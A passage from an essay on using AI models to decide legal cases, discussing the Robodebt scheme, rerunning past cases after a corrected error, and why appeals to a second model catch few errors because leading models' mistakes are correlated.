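Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme that estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual earnings, then demanded repayment of benefits. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won because an average could not prove that they owed anything. The government did not take these cases to a higher level, where a published ruling would have drawn attention to the problem. Although people could appeal throughout, one person's win did not help others, and the government kept using the method until 2019. It later agreed to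 refund about 470,000 debts.

Courts could reduce this problem by having the program refer any unfamiliar point of law to a judge before deciding the case. They could also allow a judge to rule on an important point after the parties have settled. If an appeal shows that the program misread a rule, the court can correct its instructions and rerun every earlier case to find the people whose results the mistake changed. This last measure is the most useful, and it is almost impossible when humans make the decisions.

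These people would get a correction without having appealed, which has the same effect in the formula as a higher q. The court would have to decide how far back to make corrections, because some winners would have spent the money in good faith. Even so, if the court can find everyone affected by a known mistake, it has little excuse for helping only the person who complained.

### Appeal to a second model

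Models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. A government that sent appeals to a second model to save money might therefore leave the first model's errors uncorrected.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much language models' errors overlap when they choose the better of two answers to a prompt. The researchers created ten evaluators by giving each of five small models two kinds of prompt. The average correlation between two evaluators' errors was 0.21, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The researchers calculate how many independent evaluators a group of n is worth as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. By this formula, the ten evaluators together carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

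Stronger models' errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Using different suppliers made little difference, since leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another.

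None of these tests involved court cases, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. But if two models each decided 8% of cases wrongly and their errors had the same correlation of 0.56, the second would correct only about 40% of the first one's mistakes that reached it on appeal. If their errors were unrelated, it would correct 92%. In the example of 10,000 cases, appeals to the second model would leave about 751 wrong outcomes, compared with 686 after appeals to a human.

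Using a less similar model for the appeal may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models shared far fewer errors with the small ones, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. An appeal to a small model would be more independent but much less reliable.

A second model could be more useful before any appeal. On the same assumptions, the two models would disagree in about 650 of the 10,000 cases, and the first model would be wrong in about half of these. If judges decided all the cases where the models disagreed, with the same success rate as in the appeals, about 557 wrong outcomes would remain, compared with 686 under appeals alone. Judges would also hear about 650 cases instead of 1,120.

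The appeal would still be necessary, because both models would give the same wrong answer in about 476 cases, and comparing their answers would not reveal those errors. If both treated the mechanic's note as accurate, for example, only the owner would have a reason to say that the call had been about collecting the car.
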